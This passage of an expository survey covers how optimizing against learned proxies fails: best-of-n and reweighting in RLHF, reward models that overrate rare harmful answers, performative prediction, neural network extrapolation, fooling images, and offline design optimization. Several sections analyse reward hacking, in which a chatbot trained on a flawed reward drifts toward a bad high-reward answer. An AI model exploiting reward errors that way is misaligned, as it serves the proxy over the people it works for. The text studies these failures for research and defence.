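The formula gives about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n draws rarely include the same output twice. With only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence is at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats, for any n.

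Choosing the best of n outputs can't make any output more than n times as likely, because the base process has to produce an output before it can be chosen. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-billion output is chosen, on average, at most once in a million searches.

A search can also reweight outputs by the exponential of their score r(y):

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

A smaller λ makes the search favour high scores more. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that this formula maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. It therefore describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train a chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point.

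Reweighting gets the highest possible average score for a given divergence. If base scores follow a normal distribution, a divergence of 5.9 nats gives an average score 3.4 standard deviations above the base average, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. But as λ shrinks, there is no fixed limit on how many times likelier a rare output can become. An output with zero base probability stays at zero, but this offers little protection with a language model, which gives almost every possible text some tiny probability.

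A gradient search can reach designs that the base process would never produce, because it starts from one design and repeatedly changes it a little in whichever direction raises the predicted score fastest. It also reaches extreme scores much faster than random drawing does.

Steps along the slope of a model's predicted score tend to increase the model's error as well as the true value. The predicted score is the true value plus the error, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. When a design has many adjustable features, two unrelated slopes are nearly at right angles, so a step along their sum raises both quantities. Once the true value levels off, further steps raise only the error. How fast the error grows depends on how the model behaves far from its training data.

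Reinforcement learning combines features of reweighting and gradient search. It follows a gradient, but it adjusts the chatbot's parameters rather than a particular answer, and it learns only from answers the chatbot produces. Because the chatbot changes during training, it can gradually come to write answers it would almost never have written at the start.

Engineers can also keep a search close to the data. Fath Lipaei and colleagues limited theirs to wings within a set distance of the training examples. When they simulated 20 of the chosen wings at three speeds each, the model's normalized error was 0.0228, almost the same as the 0.0223 on random test wings and well below the 0.0595 on a test set built to differ from the training data. The search also allowed for the model's estimated uncertainty, which may explain part of the low error.

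### A bad answer with the highest reward

In Gans's example, a prompt has only three possible answers. The reward is 0.6 times an answer's quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which raters happened to favour but which is unrelated to quality.

| Answer | Base probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
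| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the base distribution the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, so anyone who tested the reward on ordinary answers would think well of it. Yet the worst answer earns the highest reward. The two kinds of search that stay within the base distribution give these results:

| Search | Chance of answer C | Average quality | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
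| None | 2% | 0.743 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| Best of 19 | 32% | 0.741 | 1.11 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.466 | 3.10 |
| Reweighting, λ = 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| Reweighting, λ = 0.035 | 7% | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting, λ = 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| Reweighting, λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 | 2.30 |

A mild search mostly replaces B with A, which improves quality. Once B has almost disappeared, nearly all the remaining cases are A or C, and between those two a higher reward means lower quality. The correlation of 0.88 was correct, but it depended on B making up half the cases, and the search removed B. As the search gets stronger, average quality approaches 0.4, the quality of C.

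C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, which protects the reweighted model until λ is very low. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the small margin doesn't protect it, and nineteen draws are enough to bring its average quality below that of the untrained model.

Gans proves that reweighting never lowers average quality if the reward equals quality, so the damage here comes entirely from the spurious part of the reward. He recommends a larger λ when the reward may be wrong. When objectives may change, he argues for keeping the base model general and selecting among its answers afterwards. Selecting afterwards wouldn't help in this example, though, because a selector that uses the same reward also picks C.

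### What accuracy on the data can guarantee

Two theorems show how far making a model more accurate on average can remedy this. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) considers someone who must choose a limited number of items but has seen only the values of randomly drawn sets of items. Its main result concerns coverage functions. For example, the items could be newspapers in which a company might advertise, and the value of a set could be the number of people who read at least one of them.

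If the company could look up the value of any set of papers, it could get at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible value by repeatedly adding the paper that reaches the most new readers. It could also use random samples to learn a model accurate to within any chosen percentage on almost all sets drawn the same way. Yet Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value from such samples alone. This holds however the company draws its samples, even with unlimited computing time, provided the number of samples grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of papers.

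In their proof, Balkanski and colleagues hide one good group of papers among many bad ones. Papers in the good group share few readers, so buying the whole group reaches many people, while those in a bad group share so many that the total soon levels off. The overlaps are arranged so that a few papers from a good group reach exactly as many people as a few from a bad one. They also add "masking" papers, which would reach everyone if the company bought more of them than its budget allows.

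A small random set contains only a few papers from each group, so its value is the same whichever group is good. A large random set almost always contains enough masking papers to reach everyone, so its value doesn't depend on which group is good either. The company may learn which papers belong together, but it has to guess which group to buy.

Balkanski and colleagues constructed this worst case, and they assume that the company can't test anything new. They also measure success against the best possible choice. The company can always do as well as the best affordable set in its sample, so the theorem shows that it may miss a large gain but doesn't show that it must suffer harm. Samples are enough for simpler functions. If the values of items add up, the company can get almost the best total, as long as its samples include and exclude each item often enough. If a set is worth only as much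 as its best item, samples can be enough to find an optimal set even when nobody could learn the function everywhere.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later results of the same kind, including one for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimize when known. For some convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from a polynomial number of samples. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several standard optimizers, the model needs to be accurate only on the path the optimizer will take, but a fixed dataset may contain little from that path.

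*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much regret can result from maximizing a reward model whose average error on its data distribution is low. If that distribution gives every possible action in every situation a nonzero probability, a low enough average error keeps regret below any chosen limit. This is because the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere as the average error approaches zero, until a policy that is best under the learned reward is also good under the true one.

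But the error may have to be too low to achieve, because the average weights each mistake by how often it appears in the data. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, overrating it by the full range of the true reward adds only a millionth of that range to the average error. Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed limit on the average error, some realistic data distributions allow large regret. They take a bad policy whose actions are rare in the data and construct a reward model that gives those actions a very high reward but is correct everywhere else. The bad policy then maximizes the learned reward, while the average error stays within the limit.

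In Lukas Fluri's summary of the same title, the rare action is a harmful chatbot answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A developer could add such answers to the training data, but there are many other odd styles. If there are 1,000 such styles, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of the data. With enough separate ways to do badly, no data distribution is safe at a given error level.

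Developers who use RLHF usually regularize it with a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. Fluri and colleagues prove that large regret is still possible with this penalty if, for every prompt, some bad answer has a low enough base probability. This holds even when the base model generates the answers that people compare. Moving all probability to an answer with base probability p incurs a penalty of λ × log(1/p), where λ is the penalty's weight. That is 13.8λ for a one-in-a-million answer and 20.7λ for a one-in-a-billion answer, so the penalty rises by half while the answer's weight in the average error falls a thousandfold. The reward model can therefore overestimate a rare answer by enough to outweigh the penalty while hardly affecting the average error.

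The penalty works better if something also limits the overestimate. If the reward model's scores can't differ by more than 1, reweighting can't make any answer more than e^(1/λ) times as likely. At λ = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000 times, so a one-in-a-billion answer remains rarer than one in 45,000. At λ = 0.05 it is nearly 500 million times, which gives almost no protection. A stronger penalty is safer against rare answers, but it also holds back improvement and leaves the chatbot with more of the base model's existing faults.

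These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution unsafe if even one reward model with low error would lead to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is not yet known how many of RLHF's failures have this cause. The theorems show that low test error alone does not guarantee low regret, but they do not show that optimization will usually go wrong.

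### When choices change the data

Engineers can often measure the designs that a search proposes, add the results to the data, refit the model and search again. At each round, the training data influence which designs come next, but the true relation between a design and its outcome stays the same. A protein's brightness, for example, doesn't depend on which model proposed it. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*.

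In standard covariate shift, the new cases differ from the training cases but are independent of them. Under feedback, one chance error can both distort the model's predictions and affect which cases the search proposes. If a laboratory overestimates one protein's brightness, the model will overrate similar proteins, and the search will propose them. Measuring those proteins then exposes the mistake. An underestimate can go uncorrected for longer, because the search passes over similar proteins and nobody measures them.

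Fannjiang and colleagues tested their methods on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had already measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so the true value of any design was known. Fannjiang and colleagues trained models on 96 to 384 of the combinations and chose new ones by exponential reweighting, with 1/λ set to 0, 2, 4 or 6. For each chosen protein, they calculated an interval with at least a 90% chance of containing its measured brightness.

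Stronger searches for blue brightness found brighter proteins, even as the intervals widened. With 96 training examples and 1/λ at 4 or 6, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness in the dataset, so the model gave almost no information about the proteins it had helped to choose. For red brightness, the predictions kept rising when 1/λ went above 2, so an engineer who looked only at them would have seen no reason to stop. But the bottom of a protein's interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the original proteins.

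Some predictions change the outcomes they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ, and call the model's error on its own D(θ) its performative risk. A model with the lowest possible performative risk is performatively optimal. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the cases it produces, so that retraining on those cases wouldn't change it.

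The two can differ, as one of the paper's formulas shows when applied to the bank. Suppose that 70% of high-risk applicants and 30% of low-risk ones would default if predictions had no effect. For each percentage point that the bank's prediction is above or below 50%, the actual default rate rises or falls by 0.2 points. If the bank predicts 70% for the high-risk group, 74% default. If it retrains and predicts 74%, 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%.

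That model is stable but not optimal. If the bank predicted 83%, about 77% would default. That prediction would be too high, but the average squared error over both groups would fall from 0.188 to 0.183 because the outcomes would be easier to predict. Prediction error is a proxy, and minimizing it means charging high-risk applicants rates that push more of them into default. This is closer to causal Goodhart than to extremal Goodhart, because the bank's action changes the outcomes and can do so even at ordinary values.

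Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β is a limit on how fast the loss's slope can change. If the data respond too strongly, the model can swing back and forth forever. For example, a navigation app could predict that a road will be clear, which fills the road, then predict congestion, which empties it.

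When the loss is sufficiently curved and the data respond only weakly to the model, every stable model is close to an optimal one. Without such conditions, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk, as in a case described in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they bring about, even within many different groups, while its performative risk is as high as possible. A bank that checks only whether its predictions come true would not notice the high risk.

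## What learned models predict far from their training data

A search that goes beyond the training data relies on predictions nobody has checked against measurements. Those predictions depend mostly on the model's form, which someone chose before fitting it to the data.

### Four models fitted to one curve

Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and four models learn it from many slightly noisy measurements with x between −3 and 3. All four can match the curve closely in that range.

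A polynomial adds up powers of x, each multiplied by a fitted weight. If the analyst allows powers up to the fourth, the fit will usually give x⁴ a small weight because of noise in the data. The formulas 1.1x² − 0.01x⁴ and 0.9x² + 0.01x⁴ both stay within 0.25 of the true curve over the whole range. Far beyond that range, the x⁴ term becomes larger than the x² term, so the first formula falls without limit while the second rises.

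A decision tree divides the range of x into intervals and predicts the average training value in each. If its last interval starts at 2.5, it predicts about 7.6 for every higher x.

A Gaussian process predicts from nearby data. With the standard kernel, a training point's influence is multiplied by e^(−d²/2) at distance d (in units of a length scale, here 1). This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at 3. Far from the data, the prediction returns to a preset average, here the training average of 3, and the predicted uncertainty rises to its maximum.

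A ReLU neural network consists of units that each output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. With one input, the network's graph is a chain of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever. If the network is trained to fit x² on inputs up to x = 3, where the slope is 6, it predicts about 6x − 9 from there on.

| | x = 3 | x = 10 | x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 9 | 100 | 400 |
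| Polynomial with −0.01x⁴ | 9.1 | 10 | −1,160 |
| Polynomial with +0.01x⁴ | 8.9 | 190 | 1,960 |
| Decision tree | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Gaussian process | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU network | 9 | 51 | 111 |

An optimizer that can choose any x from 0 to 20 only needs a model that ranks the options correctly, even if the predicted values are wrong. The ReLU network is off by 289 at x = 20 but still leads to the best choice. The Gaussian process leads to a choice near the edge of the data, and the tree predicts no gain from going further. But all these predictions would be the same if the true curve turned down at x = 4. The network would then lead to one of the worst choices, and the other two models would lead to a much better one.

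### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU network with finitely many units has finitely many bends, so its predictions must eventually become straight along any line out of the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens. Their theorem concerns a two-layer network f trained by gradient descent to minimize squared error. Let v be any direction from the origin and t the distance travelled along it. As t grows,

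f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h

for any further distance h, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the network's slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, random starting weights of a certain scale, and infinitely small training steps. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each one, starting at the edge of the training data. According to their appendix, R-squared was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, although the main text says it always was. For most of the networks, the predictions were close to a straight line almost immediately outside the training data.

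These networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear targets well, but only if the training data covered every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues fixed one input at 0.1, or allowed only positive values, the errors were much larger even though the target was still linear. Real data often have such gaps. For example, a photo collection may show camels only in deserts.

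The slope depends on which direction an optimizer moves in, and a design with a hundred adjustable features can change in countless directions. The data may barely constrain the slope in many of them. In any direction with a positive slope, the predicted score rises indefinitely, so an optimizer moving that way stops only at a limit someone has set.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² on the same range, from −3 to 3, with other kinds of unit. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are smooth and common in language models, grew in a nearly straight line on both sides. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but fitting a symmetric curve takes units that face both ways. At x = 200 and x = −200, the GELU network predicted about 1,100 and 1,180, when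 the true value is 40,000.

More data didn't change the form of the predictions. When Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 12 ReLU units on 150 points instead of 5, the error inside the range fell about eightfold, mainly because the bends were better placed. They argue that extra layers likewise add detail only where there are data.

They also claim more broadly that a model generalizes outside its data only if it has the same structure as the process that produced the data. A ReLU network trained on |x|, which consists of two straight lines meeting at a corner, extrapolates with almost no error as long as the corner is in the training range. The claim is convincing as a condition for exact answers, but many uses don't need them. The GELU network stayed fairly close to the parabola out to twice the training range, and a wrong model can still rank options correctly.

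Engineers can sometimes help a network work outside its training range by building in the right structure. Xu and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes to find the largest number of connections at any node. With suitable training graphs, the networks also worked on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes if their last step took a maximum, but not if it took a sum.

Networks can fail to extrapolate even when their units resemble the target. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) trained networks on repeating signals, using units that contained a sine wave. The networks consistently failed to continue the signals. Training often pushed the waves to a high frequency, where they served as nearly straight segments joining the data points.

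### Why image models drift towards an average

Models of images and text often behave more like the Gaussian process. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards a constant close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. That guess is the average training value for a model trained on squared error, while for a classifier it is a probability for each class equal to that class's share of the training data.

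Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training makes the weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so they produce a weaker signal, which weakens further in later layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues calculated that with zero signal in a late layer, their networks would output something close to the best constant guess.

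This can make a model fail safely. In one test, a model earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class earns −3.5 points on average, so a network trained to predict rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier, which predicts only the most likely class, never abstained.

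Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They changed images of handwritten digits slightly, in the direction that most increased a classifier's error. These adversarial images were more out-of-distribution than ordinary digits, yet the classifier's predictions were further from the constant, and the signals were stronger in every layer. They suggest that the optimization had aligned the images more closely with the network's weights.

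The other exception, which involved no adversary, was a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates drifted towards the average when the photographs were blurred, but rose when they contained speckled noise. The model may have learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the drift with the straight lines by pointing to differences between the models. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, and many image models contain normalization layers that keep signals within bounds. A simple regression network with few inputs has neither limit.

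The two groups also move away from the data differently. Xu and colleagues make the inputs ever larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly change the content of an image without making its pixel values much larger, and their theorem applies only to inputs of limited size. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, so an unfamiliar pattern that produces a weak signal at ordinary size can produce a strong one when it is large enough.

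The drift is also an average over inputs that nobody selected for their scores. If most unfamiliar options get a middling score, one picked at random will probably lose to a good familiar option. An optimizer, however, searches for the unfamiliar options that score unusually high.

### Images that fool classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that would maximize the confidence of AlexNet, a classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Their program made random changes to images and kept any that raised the confidence for some class. When it changed pixels independently, the median confidence reached only 22%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median was 88%, similar to that for real photographs. People couldn't recognize the objects in either kind of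 image.

The patterns were related to their labels, though. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and many images repeated one detail. A search only needs to find features that separate a class from the others, and an image can contain those features without showing the object.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later classifiers. They also tried a simpler search, which starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps the changes that raise confidence. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

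| Classifier | Evolved patterns | Evolved pixels | One change at a time | One change at a time, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 99.99% |

ResNet-50 resisted the older methods best, but the simpler search fooled it too, by changing little more than 1% of the image. The newest classifier, ViT-B/16, took the fewest attempts to fool. For the last column, Gupta and colleagues had retrained each classifier to recognize fooling images as an extra class. They retrained only the final layer and allowed the search three times as many attempts, so more thorough retraining might help more. Retraining did help against evolved pixels, which now gave ResNet-50 a median confidence of only 2.6%.

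More recent image models have the same weakness. CLIP and DINOv3 turn a picture into a list of numbers, and search engines treat similar lists as a sign of similar content. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started with a white image and made 50,000 attempts to raise its similarity to a target, such as the caption "a photo of a irish water spaniel". The results still looked almost blank, and on average less than 1% of their colour values had changed. In CLIP, their average similarity to the captions was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the right objects. In DINOv3, where the targets were averages of real photographs, the nearly blank images had a higher median similarity than real photographs but a lower mean.

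For comparison, images with the same number of random changes matched their targets no better than chance. Both these images and the ones found by search were nearly blank and unlike any training photograph, so the difference in matching came from the search.

When Gupta and colleagues added 1,000 of the optimized images to a collection of 1.28 million photographs, the image built for a given caption came first in 32% of searches. But compressing, cropping or blurring the images made them much less effective, and an image built for one model rarely worked on another.

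### Whether larger models and ensembles do better

Kang and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect larger networks to make more cautious predictions. In their simplified setting, deeper and wider networks respond to a narrower set of patterns, so the signal from an unfamiliar input fades more easily. *From What to How* (2025) adds some evidence from existing images, reporting that larger versions of CLIP are consistently better at telling real examples of a class from misleading look-alikes.

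The nearly blank images provide a direct test with optimized inputs. After the same 50,000 attempts, the finished image was more similar to its intended target than to any of 999 other targets 96.5% of the time on the small version of DINOv3, 85.8% on the medium one and 72.5% on the large one. Larger models failed less often, but even the largest failed in most cases. The comparison covers one family of models and a fixed number of attempts, so it doesn't show how much of the larger models' advantage would remain after a longer search.

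An ensemble is a set of separately trained models. Users average their predictions and treat disagreement as a warning. Averaging can't fix the shape of the predictions, because the average of several straight lines is another straight line. Disagreement can also be far smaller than the error. If several ReLU networks fitted to x² have slopes that differ by 0.2 beyond x = 3, their predictions differ by 3.4 at x = 20, where all of them are wrong by nearly 300.

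Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of six networks on part of the function sin(x² + y²), which always lies between −1 and 1. At points further from the origin than the training data, the ensemble's error was above 4, and the disagreement between the networks was less than a quarter of that. On another curve, which falls with the square of the distance, the disagreement was only 9% of the error. The networks had the same form and training data, so they tended to make the same mistake. These were small networks on simple functions, and larger or more varied ensembles may do better.

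An ensemble of different kinds of model might expose many of the nearly blank images, because they rarely transferred between models. But Gupta and colleagues built each image against a single model, whereas an optimizer facing an ensemble would search for inputs that score well with every member. Nguyen and colleagues showed that such inputs can exist when they found, without searching for them, images that two differently trained networks both classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

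## Designing by optimizing a learned model

Engineers and biologists often have to trust a learned model's predictions about designs nobody has made, because making and testing each one is slow or expensive. A laboratory might have brightness measurements for fifty thousand variants of a protein and want a brighter one. In offline model-based optimization, the laboratory fits a model, called a surrogate, to those measurements, searches for the design with the highest predicted score, and measures nothing new until the search is over. The proxy is the design's predicted score, and the goal is its actual score.

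Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, contrast offline optimization with online optimization, where measurements continue during the search. An engineer who can keep measuring has reason to try uncertain designs, because the results correct the model, but has reason to avoid them when no more measurements are possible. Kim, Gu and colleagues call it "objective hacking" when a search exploits the surrogate's errors in regions without data.

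### Climbing the fitted model

The simplest method, often called naive gradient ascent, works as follows:

1. Fit a neural network f̂ to the known designs and their scores by minimizing the average squared error.
2. Run a gradient search on the predictions from a known design x₀: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f̂(xₜ), where η sets the size of the step.
3. Stop after a fixed number of steps and return the last design.

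The predicted score keeps rising if the steps are small enough, but the true score may not. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues checked the true score after every step. Naive gradient ascent could find good designs if someone picked the right number of steps by hand, but further steps soon made the designs worse.

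One task, Ant, describes the body of a simulated walking robot with 60 numbers. The best robot in the data scored 0.565. Naive ascent returned 128 robots, the best of which scored 0.293 on average over eight runs, while the median robot scored 0.134, so it would have been better to return the best robot in the data unchanged.

A search for molecules shows where such errors come from. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) looked for molecules with a high penalized logP, a score that rewards repelling water and penalizes rings of atoms. Their surrogate's root-mean-square error was 4.6 over the whole dataset but 25.5 for the 2.7% of molecules with at least two rings. These figures imply an error below 2 for the other molecules. An unrestrained search chose a molecule with two rings, from the group where the surrogate's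 error was largest. When that search could submit only one molecule, its submissions scored −52.5 on average, compared with 11.3 for the best molecule in the data.

### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues changed how the surrogate learns and left the search almost as it was. Training a conservative objective model (COM) repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of real designs and climb 50 steps from each on the current model. The designs at the end are ones the model probably overrates.
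2. Adjust the network to lower its predictions for those designs, raise its predictions for real designs, and fit the known scores.

After training, the search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has pushed predictions down. The network minimizes

α × (average of f̂ over climbed designs − average of f̂ over real designs) + ½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)² over real designs

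where y is the measured score and α is the weight on conservatism. The effect is easiest to see for a network that could set every prediction separately. If p(x) is how common a design is in the data and μ(x) is how common it is among the climbed designs, the loss is lowest when

f̂(x) = y − α × (μ(x)/p(x) − 1)

With α = 0.1, if a design is 11 times as common among the climbed designs as in the data, the model predicts a score 1 point below the measured one. The prediction for a design that climbing never reaches is 0.1 points above its measured score. As training lowers some predictions, the next round of climbing ends at different designs, and training then lowers the predictions for those too.

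If α is too small, the model still predicts overly high scores for strange designs, and if it is too large, the search can't move beyond designs like those in the data. Engineers can't tune α by testing designs, so Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ on how far the average prediction for designs found by climbing the model's predictions may exceed the average for real ones. Training raises α when the gap is above τ and lowers it when the gap is below. They rescaled all scores to have a standard deviation of 1, then used τ = 0.5 for designs made of continuous numbers and τ = 2 for sequences.

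They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the network and the true score, that if α is large enough, the model's average prediction for climbed designs is no higher than their average true score. The model may still predict too high a score for a particular design.

Their tests used seven tasks from Design-Bench, a widely used set of benchmarks for this problem. Each method returns 128 designs, and researchers usually report the score of the best one. The table also gives the median score, which shows how well a typical design does.

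| Task | Design | Best in data | Naive ascent, best of 128 | Naive ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | Robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | Robot controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | Material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| GFP | Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.86 |
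| TF-Bind-8 | DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR | DNA, 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

When each method was scored by the best of its 128 designs, COMs averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks and naive ascent averaged 0.750. COMs were also the only method to beat the best known design on every task. But most of their lead over naive ascent came from Hopper, where they scored about 2.1, and from Ant. On the other five tasks, the best designs from naive ascent were about as good on average.

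The medians show how much picking the best of 128 attempts helps. On Hopper, naive ascent's best controller slightly beat the best in the data, but its typical controller barely worked. The typical COMs controller did better, but the typical COMs design was still worse than the best known one on Hopper, Ant and Superconductor.

### Generating designs near the known ones

Generative methods learn what real designs look like as well as how they score. Kim and colleagues explain them with Bayes' rule:

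p(design | high score) ∝ p(design) × p(high score | design)

Suppose a surrogate gives a strange design a 90% chance of a high score and an ordinary one a 9% chance. If the strange design is a thousand times rarer, it gets only a hundredth of the ordinary design's weight. This protects against strange designs that the surrogate overrates, but it also gives little weight to an excellent design unlike any in the data, because that design will be rare too.

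Some of these methods train a network to produce a design directly from a score. The engineer then asks for a score higher than any in the data. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* that this mapping is hard to learn because many different designs can have the same score. The network must also still extrapolate, because it has seen no examples of designs with the requested score.

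Yao and colleagues instead use a critic, a second network trained to distinguish real designs from the ones the search proposes. The search maximizes the predicted score minus a penalty for designs that look less realistic than the average real design, and a separate calculation keeps adjusting the penalty's size.

Sequence methods arrange known designs into sequences that run from poor to good, train a model on them, and use it to extend the sequences past the best known designs. Qian and colleagues found that sorting designs by score, as an early method, BONET, did, gives sequences that jump between unrelated designs. Their method, UGTL, builds each sequence of 64 designs by moving between near neighbours, favouring moves in the direction that a group of surrogates predicts will help. It then trains a generative model on the half of the sequences that improve most. The surrogates still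 choose which of the generated designs to return, so their errors can still affect the result.

A related approach trains the surrogate on the differences in score between designs, because these matter more than the scores themselves to a search that climbs towards higher scores. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) show in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* that a surrogate's slopes become much less accurate when data are scarce. They generate many synthetic functions that resemble the known data, train the surrogate on sequences of increasingly good designs from those functions, and then train it on the real measurements. They report better designs from small datasets, but the method relies on the true function resembling the synthetic ones where nobody has measured it.

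### Ranking designs instead of predicting their scores

Finding the best design depends more on ranking designs correctly than on predicting their exact scores, so a ReLU network that badly underestimated x² could still lead to the best choice. Small errors can also lead to the wrong choice if they change the ranking. For example, if two designs have true scores of 1.0 and 0.9, a model that predicts 0.94 and 0.95 ranks the worse design first.

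Learning to rank therefore trains the surrogate on pairs. If design a scored higher than design b, one common loss is

max(0, β − (f̂(a) − f̂(b)))

which is zero once the model puts a above b by at least β. Adding a constant to every prediction leaves the loss unchanged.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, give a theory of when this helps. They call a design near-optimal if its score is within ε of the best possible. The ranking error is the chance that a model puts a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one. If the true scores in every such pair differ by at least γ, then

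ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) × (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the rest)

This guarantee is very weak when γ is small. If γ is 0.1 and both mean squared errors are 0.001, the model is typically off by only 0.03, but the formula guarantees only that it misorders no more than 80% of pairs. For a model trained on ranking, the limit has no 1/γ² factor. It is the sum of the share of training pairs the model misorders, terms that shrink as the data grow, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter.

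The theory gives a reason to expect ranking to help, but the evidence comes mainly from experiments. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking provably beats predicting values when γ is small, the ranking model fits its training pairs well and the mismatch is moderate. That is too strong, because both formulas are upper limits on mistakes, and the method with the higher limit doesn't necessarily make more of them. Their final limit for models that predict values also has no mismatch term, so the two limits aren't directly comparable.

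The mismatch term can grow with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. Lyu and colleagues tested three models, including their own, on a function with a known formula, and the ranking error of all three rose with distance from the data. Ranking makes better use of the data but still requires extrapolation, and the impossibility theorems for optimizing from samples apply to it too.

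Their method treats the top 20% of known designs as stand-ins for near-optimal ones and trains mostly on pairs of one top design and one from the remaining 80%. Its average rank among seven recent methods on five Design-Bench tasks was 1.6, ahead of an earlier ranking method at 2.6. Yang and colleagues also use ranking. Their surrogate also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and its training discourages predictions well above the scores of a design's nearest neighbours.

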